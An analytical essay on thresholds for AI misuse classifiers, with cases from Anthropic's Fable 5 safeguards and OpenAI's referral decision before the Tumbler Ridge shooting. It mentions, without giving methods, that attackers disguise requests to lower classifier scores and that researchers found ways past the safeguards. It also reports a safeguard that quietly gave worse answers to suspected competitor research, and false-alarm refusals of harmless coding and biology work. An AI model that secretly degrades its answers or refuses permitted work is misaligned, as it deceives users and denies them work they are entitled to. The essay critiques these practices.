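Anthropic replied that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and that a narrower classifier would have taken weeks or months longer to build. Without the broad classifier, it would have held the model back from everyone. Compared with no release, false alarms took nothing away from biology users, and people in other fields gained a better model. This is a reasonable argument for the launch, but it got weaker every week because the alternative soon became a better classifier instead of no release.

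Another of the company's reasons was that attackers try to lower their scores, while the threshold formula treats scores as fixed. If disguising a harmful request lowers its score from 0.9 to 0.3, a threshold of 0.2 still catches it but a threshold of 0.5 doesn't. Anthropic says the workarounds for its safeguards reported by the end of June mostly let users make requests in the margin, which are very unlikely to be harmful, and not the dangerous requests beyond it. The margin is therefore worth more than it appears from ordinary test data.

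### Visible and invisible safeguards

At launch, Fable 5 gave less effective answers when it flagged a request as a possible attempt to develop a competing frontier language model, and it did not tell the user. After an outcry from researchers, Anthropic apologised within days and began sending these requests to Opus 4.8, with the switch visible to the user.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard, the company said, can be narrower, with "very few false positives".

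Fewer false alarms are an advantage only if each one isn't much more harmful. If the invisible safeguard flags a tenth as many benign requests but each false alarm does twenty times the harm, the total harm from false alarms doubles. A false alarm the user can't see could easily be that much worse, because the user may rely on a poor answer and has no reason to try another model or complain. The operator also loses the complaints that would help it find its mistakes.

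Secrecy also harms users whom the classifier never flags. A researcher comparing models can't tell whether a bad result comes from the model or the safeguard, so every result becomes less trustworthy. F1, the C-score and net benefit all leave out this harm because they treat a benign case that passes as harmless.

### What Anthropic reported about missed harms

Anthropic changed the safeguards several times after launch. To judge each change, an outsider needs to know how it affected both missed harms and false alarms.

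| Release | Reported effect on users | Reported evidence on missed harms |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, June | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions | An outside tester's single-message cyberattack requests all failed; over 1,000 hours of paid testing found no general way around the safeguards |
| Redeployment, July | More flags on harmless coding and debugging, with no figure | The new classifier blocks one reported technique in over 99% of cases |
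| Biology update, August | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | The classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful content, with no figure |
| Fable 5.1, September | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool | The classifiers "fully saturate" a test set of harmful cybersecurity requests |

The July change came after Anthropic withdrew the model from all users for nearly three weeks. The US government had placed export controls on it in June after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. But weaker models, including several of Anthropic's own, could find the same software flaws when the company tested them. Blocking the technique therefore probably prevented little harm, and that benefit alone doesn't seem to justify the added false alarms. The new classifier may still have been worth it to Anthropic,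 because the company developed it with the government while trying to restore access. A miss can hurt an operator far more than it hurts the public, and an operator that sets *k* from its own losses will then flag more than the public interest requires.

For biology, the missing figure could determine whether the update is an improvement. Suppose the old classifier caused 100,000 fallbacks over some period and the new one causes 15,000, and that catching one harmful request is worth as much as avoiding 10,000 needless fallbacks. Avoiding 85,000 fallbacks is then worth as much as catching 8.5 harmful requests. If the period contained 100 harmful requests, the update would be an improvement as long as recall fell by less than 8.5 percentage points. The phrase "generally trigger" could describe a larger or smaller fall than this.

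The 85% figure also combines all the company's products, so it may hide large differences between them. The effect on users was certainly uneven, since people who ask about symptoms or lab results benefited most, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model.

Fable 5.1 makes fewer cybersecurity interventions because the classifier improved and because Anthropic began to allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. If 40 of every 100 old interventions had concerned that kind of work, allowing it would account for 40 of the 60 that disappeared, and better classification for only 20. Such a policy change turns some previously correct flags into false alarms, so an evaluator should apply the same policy to both versions of the classifier before comparing them.

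Fable 5.1's system card is the most informative of these reports because it gives both recall on harmful requests and block rates on defensive work. But the classifier catches essentially everything on one test, so that test can't show whether a later version is slightly worse. For a separate test on finding vulnerabilities, the company took examples from traffic that its monitoring probes had picked out, so the test would leave out harmful requests that the probes overlook.

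Anthropic has also started to give vetted professionals more permissive safeguards. A verified biologist is less likely to be planning an attack than an anonymous user, and a false alarm harms the biologist more. Both are reasons for a higher threshold. The benefit depends on how well the vetting works, since anyone who passes it and intends misuse faces fewer obstacles.

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. For ordinary users, the pause has the same effect as a classifier that flags every request to the new model and sends it to an existing one. The pause is therefore right if the harmful share of the requests that the filter would let through is above the threshold. Benign users lose the difference between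 the new model and the best one they already have, and this loss grows as the unreleased models improve.

### The account OpenAI didn't report

Referring a user to the police is a much heavier intervention. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenes of gun violence. Human reviewers examined the account, and OpenAI banned it but didn't tell the police. On 10 February 2026, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the user killed eight people, most of them at a school, and then herself.

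An evaluator would count this account as a harm the classifier caught. The system flagged it, the reviewers agreed that it broke the rules, and the company acted. Better recall would have made no difference, because any failure came after the flag.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to a Canadian minister, writing that reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" then required for a referral (O'Leary, 2026). The attack came about eight months after the ban, so it may not have been imminent in June even if it was already planned. The reviewers may therefore have missed the threat because of the rule itself, not because they misapplied it.

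The ban had little effect on the attacker's access. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had a second account, which its system for detecting repeat offenders had missed. Even a perfect ban might not have prevented the shooting, since a person can carry one out without a chatbot. A ban can also stop the operator from monitoring a person who remains dangerous. For violence of this kind, *B* depends mainly on whether somebody outside the company can intervene.

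OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and experts in mental health and behaviour help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account under the new rules. Some of this work began several months before the letter, so not all of it may have been a reaction to the shooting.

The company has also added interventions between a ban and a police report. In July 2026 it said it would notify parents with linked accounts if their teenager breaks its rules on violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI Will Start Notifying Parents If Their Teen Has Been Kicked Off*). A mistaken message to a parent usually does less damage than a mistaken report to the police, so the threshold for notifying parents can be lower.

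The lawsuits concern what OpenAI knew. The parents of a badly wounded girl sued in March, alleging that the company had "specific knowledge" of the planning (Fortune, 2026). Thirty more complaints followed in September, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). British Columbia then sued for the cost of recovery, including rebuilding, and for a court order to change how OpenAI handles such conversations. The province alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that the company's leaders didn't act, according to *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026). OpenAI maintains that the account didn't meet its threshold at the time.

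### What one known miss can show

Any threshold short of reporting everybody will miss some attackers, so the shooting alone does not show that the threshold was too high. People hear about this account only because of what happened later, and not about the accounts that looked just as worrying but led to nothing.

Suppose that preventing such an attack is worth 10,000 needless referrals and that the police prevent one attack in five when they receive a warning. Then *k* is 2,000, and OpenAI should refer any account with more than about a 0.05% chance of leading to an attack. If one of 500 similar accounts a year led to an attack, the company should have referred them all, but if only one of 50,000 did, it should not have referred them. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real ones.

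The value of a referral also depends on how many others the police receive. If they received so many that they prevented only one attack in 50, *k* would fall to 200 and the threshold would rise to 0.5%. Lowering the threshold produces more referrals, so it can reduce the benefit of each one, as it does when reviewers get tired.

It is still fair to judge the company on what its staff knew in June 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that about a dozen employees discussed the account and that some saw warning signs. If staff did recommend a referral, that is evidence about the decision that doesn't depend on the outcome. But a long debate might only mean that the case was close to the threshold, where careful teams often disagree.

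The harm done by a referral is easier to overlook than the harm done by a shooting. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer whose conversations OpenAI passed to the FBI, which alerted the Brazilian authorities. They accused him of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers, held him for 54 days, and released him with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and says that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have prevented a murder or been a serious false alarm, and a count of referrals would include it either way.

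The lawsuits could also push OpenAI to report too many people. Missing an attacker can lead to dozens of claims and worldwide publicity, while most wrongful reports will attract no attention. The exchange rate that minimises the company's losses could therefore be higher than the one the public would choose.

### What an outsider would need to know

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 and says they are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo points out that the company gave no figures for earlier quarters, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no count of arrests or charges. The total is consistent with nine needless referrals for each real threat, if 20 of the 200 users would otherwise have attacked somebody, or with 99, if two would have.

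OpenAI does publish regular figures for child safety. *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American hotline for the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times as many per quarter as the police referrals over violence. The numbers differ partly because an abusive image is itself evidence of harm, while a referral over violence requires a prediction. The child-safety total doesn't show how many reports were correct either, but readers can at least follow it over time.

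To judge the threshold for violence, an outsider would need:

- the number of accounts that the system flagged, that reviewers read, and that OpenAI banned or referred in each quarter
- what the police found after each referral, including how often they found no threat and what happened to the user
- later outcomes for a random sample of accounts that reviewers read but didn't refer
- how often banned users opened new accounts
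- the number of needless referrals that OpenAI considers acceptable to prevent one attack

The numbers for each stage matter because OpenAI passes a case through automated detection, a first review and a deeper investigation before it contacts the police. If each stage recognises 90% of the real threats that reach it and their mistakes are unrelated, only 73% of the threats reach the police. A published recall for the classifier alone would leave out more than half of the misses.

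The third item is the hardest to supply. Attacks are so rare that the owners of even thousands of unreferred accounts might commit none, and OpenAI may never learn what those owners did. Outsiders could learn more from milder outcomes, such as later threats or arrests, and from independent experts who reread the cases without knowing how they ended.

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not said which figures it will contain. It would be useful for the company to apply both its 2025 criteria and its current ones to the same sample of accounts it has already reviewed, and publish how many it would refer to the police under each. If the police then reported how many of the extra referrals involved a credible threat, the public could see roughly how many needless referrals the current criteria add for each additional credible threat.
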